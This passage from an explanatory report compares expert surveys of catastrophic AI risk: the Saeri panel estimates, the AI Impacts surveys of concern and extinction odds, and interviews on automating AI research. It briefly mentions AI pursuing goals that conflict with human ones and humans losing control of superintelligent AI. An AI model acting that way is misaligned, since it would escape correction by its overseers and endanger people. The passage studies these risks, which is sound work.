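| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% |

These figures are much higher than the 1.5% in the worked example, but the two aren't comparable, because the catastrophes counted here included financial losses of more than $100 billion as well as events that killed more than a million people. One expert wrote that cyberattacks already exceed that financial threshold each year. Costly cyberattacks may therefore account for much of the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, so it can't be used as an estimate of the chance of mass killing.

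The category of weapons and cyberattacks also combines state weapons programmes with lone actors using ordinary AI tools, so we can't tell from it which worried the experts more. The study also listed misuse and misaligned AI separately. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opinions about AI risk, reports that some people see human misuse as the real danger instead of autonomous AI, while others think misuse makes the danger from autonomous AI worse. In most of the scenarios here, misuse does the latter.

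The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Treating those 18 as independent, at 10% each, would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. Saeri and colleagues warn against this because they did not ask for a joint probability and the outcomes are probably correlated. The categories also overlap, since an AI that helped someone make a biological weapon could belong under either weapons or dangerous capabilities.

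The panel may also have been unusually worried. Some experts nominated themselves, all rated risks in their own field, and they were not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions. Saeri and colleagues mention that forecasting tournaments produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Those tournaments used a much stricter definition, with a threshold of 800 million deaths in one case, so the gap doesn't mean that either group was wrong.

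In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed a broader population of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports how much concern 1,345 of them thought eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. For AI that lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, 73% chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and the same share did so for authoritarian rulers who use AI to control their populations. False information, such as deepfakes, ranked highest at 86%.

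The levels of concern in the survey can't be read as probabilities. A researcher could be extremely concerned about engineered viruses because an attack seems likely or because even an unlikely one would be terrible, and the survey doesn't distinguish between these reasons. The question about rulers was about control of a population, which an AI well short of ASI could help with. Neither question covered whether anyone would build an ASI or lose control of it.

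AI Impacts has also asked researchers how likely future advances in AI are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5% in 2023 and 10% in the next survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 10% of the researchers invited to the later survey replied, leaving 1,580 for the analysis, and that people at frontier companies were probably under-represented. The average answer was higher, at 18.3%, because a minority gave very high figures. The question covers every route to disaster, including accidents at careful laboratories, so the answers don't show how much of the risk comes from terrorists, rulers or anyone else.

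Answers also depend on who is asked and how. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard gave a median of about 50% on a closely related question, and attributes much of the difference from the 2023 researchers to who chose to attend. In the December 2024 survey, the researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but even odds that every occupation would be automated only by 2098. Portfolio notes that the survey's analysts could not fully explain the 56-year gap.

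A smaller study more directly addresses the step that matters most in the worked example. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, and the interviewees' most common worries were concentrated power and progress made in secret. They disagreed about how soon AI might repeatedly improve itself, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at frontier laboratories.
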